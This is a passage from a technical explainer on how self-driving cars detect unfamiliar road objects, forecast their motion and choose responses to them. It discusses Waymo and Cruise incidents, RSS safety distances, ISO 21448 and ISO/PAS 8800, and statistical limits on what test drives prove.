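More of the improvement over Trajectron++ came from HAICU's design than from the extra probabilities, which reduced the error by only 6 centimetres. That figure is an average over thousands of ordinary cars, so it may understate the benefit in a case like Tempe, where the top class was wrong. On Lyft's data the probabilities made almost no difference, because the detector was overconfident and nearly always gave one class a probability close to 1.

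### What newer systems pass on

According to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), predictors still typically receive a single class for each object, which causes errors when classes look alike, such as bicycles and motorcycles. The survey calls it promising to also give the predictor the perception network's internal features, so that less information is lost. *SUPER-AD* (2025) describes a related approach, a jointly trained system in which uncertainty about what the cameras show directly influences the planned path. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) passes on uncertainty about the class and position of map elements, but not of road users.

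*Class-Incremental Motion Forecasting* (2026) addresses the limits of a fixed class list. Its method forecasts objects' paths directly from camera images. It can learn new classes later without forgetting the old ones, with help from an open-vocabulary model that outlines objects. This could shorten the time needed to add skateboards to a car's class list, although someone would still have to add them.

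In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) tested whether better forecasts lead to better driving. They connected HAICU and Trajectron++ to the same planner, which keeps the car out of the area where another vehicle is likely to be. They also tried a basic forecast in which every vehicle keeps its speed and heading. In the simulation, the other vehicles reacted to the car, and a planning mistake affected everything that followed. Higher scores are better. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit something if nothing changed speed.

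| Forecast | Score, planning 3 s ahead | Score, planning 8 s ahead | Time to collision, 8 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.64 | 0.55 | 1.19 s |
| HAICU | 0.72 | 0.79 | 2.52 s |
| Constant speed and heading | 0.70 | 0.72 | 1.69 s |

Shah and colleagues attribute HAICU's lead to its handling of class uncertainty, but the evidence is indirect. The simulation's data contain no class probabilities, so HAICU's advantage must come from what it learned in training on the Tokyo data or from other differences in its design. The basic forecast also came close to HAICU when planning 3 seconds ahead, which suggests that an unbroken record of an object's motion helps a great deal even with a simple predictor.

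Greater uncertainty in the predictions also slows the car. Shrinking HAICU's predicted spread to a quarter of its size raised the car's progress along its route from 0.60 to 0.70 of a human driver's, but cut the time to collision from 3.19 to 2.27 seconds.

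## Choosing a response to an unfamiliar object

After the software forecasts where an object will go, the planner chooses how the car responds. The planner can choose badly even when the software has recognised a hazard. One recall, covered in the next section, came after a car entered a flooded road that its software had recognised. For an unfamiliar object, the planner has no reliable class, but it usually has a position, a size and a speed, and these determine much of what the car should do.

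### The object's path and the traffic around the car

The planner first needs to know whether the object is in the car's path or will be by the time the car arrives. A simple version of this check appears in the braking controller that Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, use for their experiments. It considers objects up to 80 metres ahead and within 1.2 metres of the middle of the car's path, and works out how hard the car would have to brake to stop short of each one. For a stationary object, that is:

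needed deceleration = speed² ÷ (2 × distance)

The controller maintains the car's speed if the largest required deceleration is below 1 metre per second squared, slows the car if it is at least 1 but below 3.5, and brakes hard if it is 3.5 or more. At 30 mph, stopping within 50 metres requires a deceleration of 1.8 metres per second squared, and stopping within 25 metres requires 3.6.

A moving object outside that corridor may enter it later. A ball 4 metres to the side of the corridor, rolling towards it at 2 metres per second, will enter it in two seconds. Software that treats unknown objects as stationary, as Uber's did, would ignore the ball until then.

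The next factors are the object's size and solidity. Lidar or stereo cameras can measure the height and width of most objects, but solidity is largely a guess, so the planner should receive it as a probability.

Some objects can also be a sign that someone is coming to get them. A child may follow a ball, and a driver may walk back along the road for the ladder that fell off his van.

The self-driving car risks being hit from behind if it brakes too hard. Suppose another car follows at the same 30 mph, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the self-driving car brakes at 8 m/s², the driver behind needs a gap of about 24 metres to avoid hitting it. If it brakes at 3 m/s², 7 metres is enough. When another car is close behind, the self-driving car therefore has good reason to brake early and gently for a ladder, but it should still brake as hard as necessary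 for a person, because hitting a person would do much more harm than a collision between the two cars.

### Slow, stop, steer round, drive over or ask

Slowing down costs little and keeps the other options open. The sensors also get more readings of the object before the car reaches it.

Stopping is the safest response to most things that block the lane, if the car has room to stop. Steering round an object requires empty space beside it, and in town it usually takes more road than stopping does. The figures in the table are for a car that responds after 0.5 seconds, then either brakes at 6 m/s² or moves 2 metres sideways with a sideways acceleration of at most 3 m/s².

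| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to move 2 m sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 11 m | 19 m |
| 30 mph | 22 m | 29 m |
| 50 mph | 53 m | 48 m |

(Earlier sections assumed harder braking, at 8 m/s². The lower rate leaves some allowance for a damp road.)

Driving over an object makes sense only if the software is fairly sure that the object is soft or flat and isn't alive.

The car can also request help from a remote assistant, a person elsewhere who gives it information or advice. An answer takes time, so the car has to slow or stop first. Assistants are more useful once the car has stopped, when they can, for example, confirm that it may cross the centre line to get round a mattress.

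### A plastic bag and a solid box

A planner can compare these options by their expected cost:

expected cost of a response = sum over the possibilities of (probability × cost)

Suppose a car encounters two objects, each either soft enough to drive over or too solid. The penalties below are invented. A penalty of 1 might stand for a few seconds' delay and 1,000 for a serious crash. The software estimates that the first object, probably a plastic bag, has a 1% chance of being solid and that the second, probably a full box, has a 60% chance.

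| Response | Cost if soft | Cost if solid | Expected cost, bag | Expected cost, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 600 |
| Slow gently, then drive over it | 2 | 300 | 5 | 181 |
| Stop, nobody behind | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Stop, car close behind | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Move into a clear lane | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

For the bag, slowing gently is the least harmful response. For the box, the car should change lanes if the next lane is clear and otherwise stop, even if another car is close behind.

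The table slightly understates the benefit of slowing down, because its figures are for a car that slows and then always drives over the object. In practice, a closer look may raise the estimated probability that the bag is solid from 1% to 50% while the car still has room to stop.

Even a small chance that the object is solid can change the best response. If the lane beside the car is occupied, stopping is better than slowing gently once that chance exceeds about 3% with nobody behind, or 19% with a car close behind. If a badly calibrated detector reports 1% when the true chance is 5%, a car with nobody behind it will therefore slow gently when it should stop.

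Every planner trades risk against delay somewhere, though people may object to assigning injuries a numerical value. Uber made this trade when it had its cars wait one second before emergency braking, which treated false alarms as worse than lost braking time. A written table at least lets someone else check the numbers.

### A ball rolls out between parked cars

A football is nearly harmless as an obstacle because it is small and light, so the rule above would let the car run over it. The danger is that a child may be running after it, and obstacle detection cannot pick up a child behind a parked car.

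Suppose hitting a child carries a penalty of 100,000 in the units above, and a child follows one ball in a hundred. Driving on then has an expected penalty of up to 1,000, compared with 2 for slowing gently. The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, but even at one in 10,000 the expected penalty of driving on would be up to 10, so slowing remains the better choice.

This example shows how much difference early slowing can make. A car is travelling at 30 mph when a ball rolls into the lane 35 metres ahead, and a child runs out at the same place 1.5 seconds later. In both columns, the car starts braking at 6 m/s² 0.5 seconds after the child appears. In the second column, it also slows for the ball at 3 m/s², starting 0.5 seconds after the ball appears.

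| | Ignores the ball | Slows for the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Speed when the child appears | 30 mph | 23 mph |
| Distance left | 15 m | 16 m |
| Outcome | hits the child at 20 mph | stops about 5 m short |

At 30 mph, the car needs 22 metres to stop but has only 15, so it couldn't stop in time even if it detected the child perfectly. At 20 mph, it would need 11 metres and could stop before reaching the child.

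The car loses this advantage if it detects the ball late. With the lidar from "Finding objects without a trained class for them", the software might not detect the ball until it is 25 metres away. Slowing at 3 m/s² in response to the ball would then be too little, and the car would hit the child at about 9 mph. Braking at 6 m/s² for the ball would stop the car about 3 metres short of the child.

To respond like this, the software needs a way to recognise a ball, such as its own class or a written prompt, and a way to connect the ball with a person. Pham Cong and colleagues mention planners that place "phantom agents", hypothetical road users, in areas hidden from the sensors. A developer could extend the ball's track backwards to the gap it came from and put a phantom child there, running towards the road. Learning the connection from recorded drives would be harder, since few will contain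 a ball with a child behind it.

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) deals with the shortage by generating examples for a driving network to learn from. A simulated car follows a set of rules as it passes a hidden area from which a pedestrian may emerge. The car slows to a safe speed on the approach and holds that speed until 0.5 seconds after the pedestrian comes into view. It then brakes at up to 8 m/s², aiming to stop a metre short. A fifth of the simulated pedestrians are children. Each scene is paired with another in which the car makes the same approach, so a network trained on both can learn to slow down for the hidden area itself, before a pedestrian is visible.

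In June 2025 Waymo posted a video of a real case involving a ball. Two small dogs chase the ball into a street lined with parked vehicles, and two children chase the dogs. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Robotaxi Stops for Kids Chasing Dogs Chasing Ball into Street*, the car braked suddenly when it detected the first dog. This is a good result, because visibility was very poor, but Waymo chose the video, so it doesn't show how often the company's cars do as well. It is also weak evidence that the software connects balls with children, because the car braked for a dog, which was in the road, and the software may well have had a class for dogs.

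### A skateboard with and without its rider

A car passing a stationary skateboard in the gutter needs to do little more than leave a bit of extra room to the side. If a skateboard is rolling across the road on its own, its rider has probably just come off it and may be lying in the road or running after it.

Suppose the board is at the left edge of the car's 2.4-metre corridor, 30 metres ahead, and rolling to the right at 2 metres per second. At 30 mph the car gets there in 2.2 seconds, but the board leaves the corridor after 1.2. Steering right to avoid the board's present position takes the car towards where the board is going, and steering left takes it towards where the board came from, where the rider is likely to be. Slowing down in the lane avoids both mistakes, and if the car still hits the board at low speed, that is better than hitting the rider.

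A skateboard with a rider moves at the speed of a bicycle, and the rider may fall at any moment. FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on video* reported a similar case in Austin, in which a person fell off a scooter into the road and a Waymo car swerved and missed them. Waymo's co-chief executive posted the video, so this is another case that the company selected, but it does show a car steering around a person as a last resort.

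A rider 1.7 metres tall who falls sideways can reach about 1.7 metres from the board. A one-metre passing gap is therefore too small, and if the next lane is occupied, the planner should stay behind the rider. After a fall, the tracker also has to follow two objects instead of one. If it keeps the old track on the rolling board and starts a new one for the person, the rider's history stays with the board's track.

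### How fast to drive past a school

In the January 2026 collision in Santa Monica, a Waymo car hit a girl who had been hidden from view, and no ball had rolled into the road first as a cue. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo said this demonstrated the car's safety benefit, because in its model a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

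In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman rejects that comparison. He is an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years. He points out that Waymo's model covers what a driver does once the child is in view, but not whether the driver should already have been going more slowly. He thinks a careful driver would have been, because a child stepping out between cars is an ordinary event at school drop-off. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

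The circumstances mostly support him. According to the NTSB, the car had just let out a passenger in front of the school, and five vehicles were queued in the opposite lane. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the SUV as double-parked, while the NTSB, which used video, places it in the queue for a stop sign. Either way, children get out of cars that are stopped in a line outside a school at 8:30 in the morning.

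Waymo's own speeds allow a rough check on whether slower driving would have helped. At a constant braking rate, the distance a car needs to stop is proportional to the square of its speed. The distance the car had available is proportional to:

17² − 6² = 253

A car can stop within that distance from any speed up to about 15.9 mph (√253). So if the girl had appeared equally far ahead of a car doing 15 mph, it would have stopped just short of her. Passing 100 metres of queue takes about 1.8 seconds longer at 15 mph than at 17 mph.

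The Autopian's *A Self-Driving Waymo Hit A Kid* disagrees, arguing that a human would probably have hit the child too and that 17 mph was well under the 25 mph limit. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco told KQED that Waymo's cars, unlike many people, keep to the limit near schools, and that a faster car would have hurt her more. Both points may be true, but they compare the car with an ordinary driver rather than the careful driver Koopman uses as his standard.

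The Waymo car may not have been speeding in the 15 mph zone it left just before the crash, although *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, on the local news site Santa Monica Next, argues that it probably was. The car had recently turned left at a stop sign, and an acceleration of only about 0.5 m/s² would take it from 15 to 17 mph in the 40 feet between the end of that zone and the crash site.

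It is also unclear whether 17 mph was already a reduced speed. In 2015 Google, whose project became Waymo, said its software drove more cautiously when the sensors detected children nearby, because they might dart out or be hidden by parked cars (quoted in Korosec, 2015, *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids*). Other children were nearby in Santa Monica, and the car's records would show whether they affected its speed. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video.

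Koopman has the stronger argument on the physics, since a difference of 2 mph was probably enough. Finding out whether a careful driver would have been going below 16 mph would require measuring drivers' speeds outside that school.

### How badly to expect others to behave

Developers can try to settle such questions in advance with rules about what other road users might do. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), the paper that introduced RSS, starts from the fact that a car cannot drive if it has to allow for the most extreme thing every other road user could do. RSS therefore requires only "reasonable" assumptions about the worst case.

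For a car following another, its formula for the smallest safe gap is:

gap = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² ÷ 2b₁ − v₂² ÷ 2b₂

Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car, t its response time, a its maximum acceleration during that time and b₁ its minimum braking afterwards. The front car has speed v₂ and might brake as hard as b₂. With both cars at 30 mph, t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b₁ = 6 m/s² and b₂ = 8 m/s², the gap is 13 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, the rear car would need 24 metres. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) similarly notes that a car guaranteed never to hit the one in front would have to allow for the strongest theoretical braking of any vehicle in the world.

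IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions a safety model should make about other road users, such as how fast they might go and how hard they might brake. It doesn't specify the values, so two cars can both follow it and drive quite differently.

Worst-case assumptions are more restrictive for pedestrians, who can change direction instantly. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a "shield", a layer of software that overrides the driving program before it reaches an unsafe state. Its model lets a pedestrian move one metre in any direction every half second. The car never broke the safety rule in simulation, but longer sensing delays meant the shield had to brake earlier. On a real street, a car at 30 mph covers its 22-metre stopping distance in 1.6 seconds, during which such a pedestrian could move 3.3 metres. The car would therefore have to slow down for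 everyone on the pavement within about three metres of its path.

Hidden people are harder still. One of the RSS rules is to be careful where visibility is limited, though *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) leaves that rule out of its analysis as too vague to formalise. The simplest exact version limits the car to a speed from which it can stop within the distance d at which someone could first appear:

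highest speed = √((at)² + 2ad) − at

With braking a of 6 m/s² and a delay t of 0.5 seconds, the limits are:

| Distance at which a person could appear | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 20 m | 29 mph |
| 10 m | 19 mph |
| 5 m | 12 mph |
| 3 m | 8 mph |

A car that passes close to parked vehicles may not detect a child until the child is five metres ahead, so this rule would limit it to 12 mph on many ordinary streets. Critics of worst-case rules say they make cars so cautious that they block traffic and confuse the people behind them. *ScenePilot* (2026) calls the RSS distances intentionally conservative, but considers this desirable for a car on the road. Companies also face commercial pressure to make their cars less cautious. Waymo has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", according to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*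 (2025).

Supporters of RSS reply that the assumptions can be adjusted. The 2017 paper says that a useful rule must produce agile driving and rejects the idea that a careful car should never affect anyone else's motion. Good planning can also make caution less disruptive. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), a simulated car approaches the crest of a hill, where its view of the road shortens. The planner slows the car early, so the emergency layer doesn't have to intervene, and the car can still stop for a stationary vehicle just over the crest.

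This reply is convincing if the assumptions change with the place and time. Expecting a child behind every stopped car is reasonable outside a school at 8:30 am but excessive on the same street at midnight. One expert interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) wanted cars to act early even when it was uncertain whether a pedestrian or cyclist was there, while another wanted them to match the speed of traffic when strictly obeying the limit would add risk.

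It's hard to choose a reasonable response to an unfamiliar object. A deer on the verge might run into the road, unlike a ladder. If the software can't distinguish the two, it has to allow for a deer, so the car will sometimes slow down for a ladder.

### Braking for nothing

A car that allows for every possibility will often brake for nothing, because even a very low error rate per image adds up. Software that processes ten images a second and wrongly reports an obstacle in one image out of 10,000 will report 3.6 false obstacles an hour.

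Official figures give little indication of how often cars brake needlessly. NHTSA's standing order on automated vehicles requires companies to report crashes, so a car that brakes hard for a shadow and isn't hit from behind goes unrecorded. The other official source is complaints. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation of unexpected braking in about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints, none of which reported a crash. Those cars had a driver and a driver-assistance system, and the number of complaints doesn't show how often the braking occurred. Most people who experience one needless jolt probably never write to the regulator, and some of the reported jolts may have had a cause that the driver missed.

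The published rates of unnecessary braking are for systems simpler than a robotaxi's. Pham Cong and colleagues ran their braking controller with a general-purpose camera detector on recorded drives from three datasets, and compared its braking with what the annotations required. When the detector processed whole images at a width of 960 pixels, 29–66% of the braking episodes were unnecessary. A robotaxi with lidar and better tracking should do far better. Raising the threshold for braking would remove some of the unnecessary episodes but cause more missed ones, and the tested system already failed to brake at all in 18–48% of the episodes that needed it.

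Slowing gently for a false alarm does little harm, so a planner can do it much more often than it can stop hard. It can ease off at the first weak sign of an object and brake hard only when the evidence is stronger or the object might be a person.

### When the fallback does the damage

If a car can't continue safely, it is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. With no driver to take over, the software has to do this itself, sometimes with advice from a remote assistant.

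A remote assistant can give a car wrong advice. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this account and adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt. By November NHTSA had opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

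A planner could treat such an answer as evidence instead of an instruction. Suppose the software is 90% sure that the signals are active, and assistants answer this question correctly 95% of the time. Before the answer, the odds that the signals are active are 9 to 1. A "No" is 19 times as likely when the signals are off as when they are active, so the odds become 9 to 19, and there is still a 32% chance that the signals are active. With children about to cross, the car should wait and ask again under the cost rule.

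Stopping can also cause problems. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's cars blocked streets, and the company had to suspend its service. KQED also describes a Waymo car in Arizona that came to rest on the foot of a teenager who was getting out, and stayed there until emergency crews lifted it off.

The worst outcome came from a car that moved when it should have stayed still. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as its fallback procedure required, with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, and California banned Cruise's driverless cars soon afterwards, as *Waymo Spotlights Safety Record* recounts.

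Pulling over is normally a better fallback than stopping in a traffic lane, where the car may cause another crash. It was the wrong one here because the software didn't account for where the woman was. If the sensors track a person up to the moment of contact and then lose sight of them, that person is probably under the car. Software that stores the person's last position can keep the car stopped until a human has checked. The same rule might have saved KitKat, the cat that went under a waiting Waymo car.

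In Santa Monica, a human remote assistant was involved in choosing the car's response. The girl got up and walked to the kerb, and the assistant called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the side of the road.

### Looking where an object would change the decision

Most of the choices in this section depend on noticing the object early, but a car's computer can't examine every part of every image in full detail. Pham Cong and colleagues propose letting the planner choose which places to examine more closely. They compare this to a driver who checks the blind spot before changing lanes, because a car there would change what the driver does.

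A method called Decision-Guided Speculative Perception starts with a quick pass over a small copy of the image, 320 pixels wide. The planner chooses a provisional action based on the detected objects. The software then adds a hypothetical object at one position after another on the ground ahead and checks whether the action would change. For a car that is holding its speed, the positions where it would change form a corridor in front of the car. The detector examines that corridor again at higher resolution, along with any detected object that led to the current action. If the action changes, the process repeats, up to three times.

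The method aims to choose the same action as a planner that receives the whole image in higher resolution. Pham Cong and colleagues prove that it does so under four conditions. Two concern the planner, and their braking controller meets them exactly. The other two are that the detector finds the same objects in a cropped image as in the whole one, and that the crops cover every object in the sensitive area. Real images meet these last two conditions only roughly, and the software doesn't check them while the car is driving.

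In tests, the action matched in 97.5–98.7% of images, and the method processed about a quarter of the pixels. Most images need no braking, so the next table covers the harder, more informative cases, which are images that required braking for an object the quick pass had missed. It compares the method with a single pass at 512 pixels, which processes slightly more pixels in total.

| Dataset | Single pass at 512 pixels | Decision-guided |
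|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 74.5% | 87.9% |
| Argoverse 2 | 81.1% | 94.3% |
| Argoverse-HD | 77.2% | 94.4% |

Where the crops are placed matters a great deal. The method found 41–75% of the missed objects that required braking, depending on the dataset, while randomly placed crops of the same size found 8–18%. The method found only 24–45% of the missed pedestrians and cyclists.

It also reduced needless hard braking in a driving simulator, from 3.97 times per run with whole images to 3.07, probably because a detector that examines less of the scene has fewer chances to report something false. On the recorded drives, the method caught a smaller share of the episodes that needed braking than using whole images did, by 2.0 to 4.2 percentage points.

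The method is limited with unfamiliar objects because its detector was trained on COCO, which has classes for skateboards and sports balls but none for ladders. The detector may therefore still find nothing when it examines a ladder more closely. Combining the search with an anomaly score or a measurement of shape might help, and it would confine those methods' false alarms to the places where they matter.

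The planner's test with hypothetical objects still works where higher resolution can't help, such as when an SUV could be hiding a child. If a child in the hidden space would make the car brake, and no sensor can confirm that the space is empty, there is a specific reason for the car to slow down before reaching it.

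## Testing before release and correcting afterwards

A developer can make a car slow down near parked cars because children are known to run out from behind them, but nobody can list everything else that might appear on a road. Before release, the developer therefore has to argue that the car will handle objects it was never tested with, and after release has to find the cases where that argument was wrong.

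### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, gives developers a way to organise the safety argument. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which concerns hazards that arise even though every part works as designed. For example, a detector may miss a ladder because it never trained on ladders, which makes its design inadequate for that situation. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken wire.

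The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car handles them safely. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | a cardboard box in daylight, which the car avoided in tests | a ladder on wet asphalt at night, which the car hit in tests |
| Unknown | a surfboard that nobody has tested and the car would avoid | a cable reel that nobody has tested and the car would hit |

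For a known unsafe scenario, developers can improve the software, add a sensor or keep the car away from places where the scenario occurs, and then test again. They have to search for unknown unsafe scenarios through varied test drives, simulations and studies of each sensor's limitations. The standard doesn't require them to find every hazard, but they have to show that the remaining risk isn't unreasonable.

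A formula that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during the Second World War gives a rough idea of how much is still unknown:

share of future encounters with new kinds ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all encounters so far

Suppose a fleet has recorded 1,000 encounters with unfamiliar objects, and 80 kinds of object have appeared exactly once. About 8% of the next such encounters should involve a kind new to the fleet. The estimate doesn't carry over to a new city, where different objects end up on the road. It also leaves out every object that neither the software nor a person noticed.

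A claim based on physical properties can cover objects that nobody has named. For example, a developer might claim that the lidar software detects anything at least 40 cm tall and 40 cm wide within 40 metres, unless it reflects very little laser light. Testers can test the car with the smallest and darkest objects that the claim covers. If the car detects those reliably, it will probably also detect a mattress or a crate. It is also clear which objects the claim leaves out, such as planks, cables and chains, and the developer needs separate evidence for those.

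### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for trained networks

An engineer can trace a safety requirement to the lines of hand-written code that meet it, but a trained network has no such lines. ISO/PAS 8800, a December 2024 specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, therefore puts much of the scrutiny on the data.

Developers following it have to specify what the training and test data must contain, check that the data meet those requirements, look for labelling errors and keep the two sets separate. For a requirement to detect children at night, for example, they might specify a minimum number of different labelled children in night scenes at each distance. They also have to analyse how the network's errors could cause harm, write an argument that links the evidence to safety, and keep monitoring the network after release.

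The specification sets no general pass mark, such as a maximum miss rate. Two companies can both follow it and accept quite different risks.

### What the law requires

Neither ISO document is itself a law. The legal rules require direct tests with a few familiar targets and mostly leave the developer to show that the car handles everything else safely.

United Nations Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways. Its tests put car, motorcycle and pedestrian targets in the vehicle's path, and a target representing a blocked lane. A UN working party finished a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving in January 2026, with a final vote due in June. The draft relies more on audits of how the developer manages safety and on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

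The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires them to detect the risk of hitting other road users or a suddenly appearing obstacle, and it gives debris and lost loads as examples. This wording covers a fallen ladder even if the detector has no class for ladders. The EU's general AI Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to separate vehicle legislation.

In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than requiring them to match the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The government planned to allow pilot taxi services from spring 2026 and to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

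The United States has no federal approval test for a driverless car's object recognition. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts mainly after release, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. The closest thing to a recognition test is a 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, originally due to apply from September 2029. Its tests use adult and child dummies, including a child dummy that runs out from behind parked cars. They also check for false alarms by driving the car over a steel plate.

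States can add their own conditions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that since April 2026 the department can also restrict particular parts of a fleet's operation. It restricted Waymo in this way in November.

### What 3,000 clean encounters prove

Suppose a car meets n objects and avoids them all. If its true failure rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

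(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. After 3,000 encounters without a failure, the developer can claim only that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A single failure among the 3,000 raises that limit to about 1 in 630.

The encounters need to be independent. If the 3,000 consist of 60 boxes that the car passed 50 times each, they may provide little more evidence than 60 independent encounters, which support a limit no tighter than 5%.

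Encounters with one kind of object are also weak evidence of how well the software detects another. Suppose 2,990 of the objects were cardboard boxes and ten were ladders. The limit for ladders has to be calculated from those ten alone, and the exact formula gives 26%. A car that misses one ladder in four could still have detected all ten. Boxes have large flat sides that reflect many laser pulses, while a ladder lying on the road is mostly gaps, so the software can detect boxes very well and ladders poorly. Pooling them makes sense only if the developer can show that the same property, such as height, determines whether the software detects both.

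It takes a lot of real driving to meet a rare object many times. If a car meets a ladder once in every million miles (an invented figure), meeting 3,000 ladders would take three billion miles. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a presentation by the company's head of machine-learning infrastructure, reports that Waymo's cars had driven over 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. At the invented rate, they would have met about 170 ladders. If they had avoided every one, that would support an upper limit of 1 in 57 on the failure rate. The cars also ran many versions of the software over those miles, and an old version's record only partly applies to a new one.

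The acceptable failure rate for an object depends on how often it appears. If ladders appear once per million miles, a fleet that drives 100 million miles a year will meet 100 of them. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean one failure every ten years. The same rate for pedestrians would be disastrous, because the fleet meets them constantly. The small risks from rare objects still add up, because there are many kinds of them.

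### Dummies, props and replayed drives

On a closed track, testers can arrange an encounter that would be rare or dangerous on a road. A belt or low platform carries child and adult dummies with moving legs across the car's path. The dummies' surfaces have to reflect light and radio waves roughly as a clothed person does, or the test won't measure how well the car detects people. For unfamiliar objects, testers can use real ladders and mattresses.

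Crash records are a good source of objects to use in tests. Waymo told NHTSA that one of its cars hit a furniture dolly at 17 mph after it fell from a truck in San Francisco. Another car hit a panel that came off a motorhome in Los Angeles, according to NHTSA's records. Both objects fell into the road in front of the car, so recognition may not have been the main problem. A report to NHTSA from Phoenix is more worrying, because the car hit what appeared to be an aluminium tool box in the middle of its lane at 24 mph, and the account mentions no braking. Another car braked for a vacuum cleaner but still touched it with a tyre, according to NHTSA.

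Test tracks are good for finding out how a failure depends on one condition, because testers can move the tool box 10 metres or repeat the run after dark. They are poor for estimating failure rates. Twenty runs at the same box on the same afternoon are not independent, and even twenty independent runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14%.

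Developers can test a new version of the software by replaying sensor data recorded on earlier drives. They can run thousands of hours overnight and see whether the new version detects an object that the old one missed. Replay works well for testing recognition, because the images and laser points are real, but less well for testing how the car responds. If the new version brakes where the original car didn't, the next recorded image shows the road from a position the car would no longer be in.

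Simulation can supply the missing views, for example by reconstructing the street with the Gaussian splatting described earlier. Waymo points out that such reconstructions break down visually when the simulated route strays too far from the original. It says its newer generator works better on such routes because it has learned to fill in what the cameras never recorded. The filled-in parts may look realistic but be wrong, so they are weaker evidence than the recording.

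### A simulated elephant

In February 2026 Waymo presented this generator, the Waymo World Model. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Engineers can describe a scene in words, change the road layout or choose how the car drives, and Waymo's model produces matching camera images and lidar points. It can also turn ordinary dashcam videos into simulations with lidar.

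Waymo's examples include an elephant, a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex and a tumbleweed the size of a car. In one video, the car follows a vehicle with furniture balanced precariously on top, a useful test of whether the software leaves more room before anything falls. Waymo gives no figures for how many such scenes the car handled correctly, so the examples show what the model can generate but not how safely the car drives.

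Success with a simulated elephant is evidence about a real one only if the simulation gets the relevant details right. The model can base its camera images on many videos of elephants, but its lidar points are harder to trust because it applies what it learned from flat video to three dimensions, and Waymo's cars have presumably recorded few elephants to check the result against. Errors in the lidar points may hardly matter for an elephant, since almost any simulated animal of that size would produce thousands of them, but a test with a ladder could depend on whether a thin metal rung returns one laser pulse or none.

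The tumbleweed is a different problem because it's unclear what the car should do. A tumbleweed that size shows up on lidar as a large obstacle, but hitting it gently would do little harm. If the simulator counts every contact as a failure, training will teach the car to brake hard for dry plants, even when a lorry is close behind.

Developers can check a simulator by simulating objects for which they also have real recordings. Suppose the detector finds 97% of simulated shopping carts but only 90% of real ones at the same distances. Its miss rate on real carts is more than three times as high, and a result for simulated ladders deserves at least as much doubt. Running more simulations won't remove that doubt. Ten thousand encounters with simulated ladders without a miss support an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the miss rate for simulated ladders, but they don't show how the miss rate differs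 for real ones.

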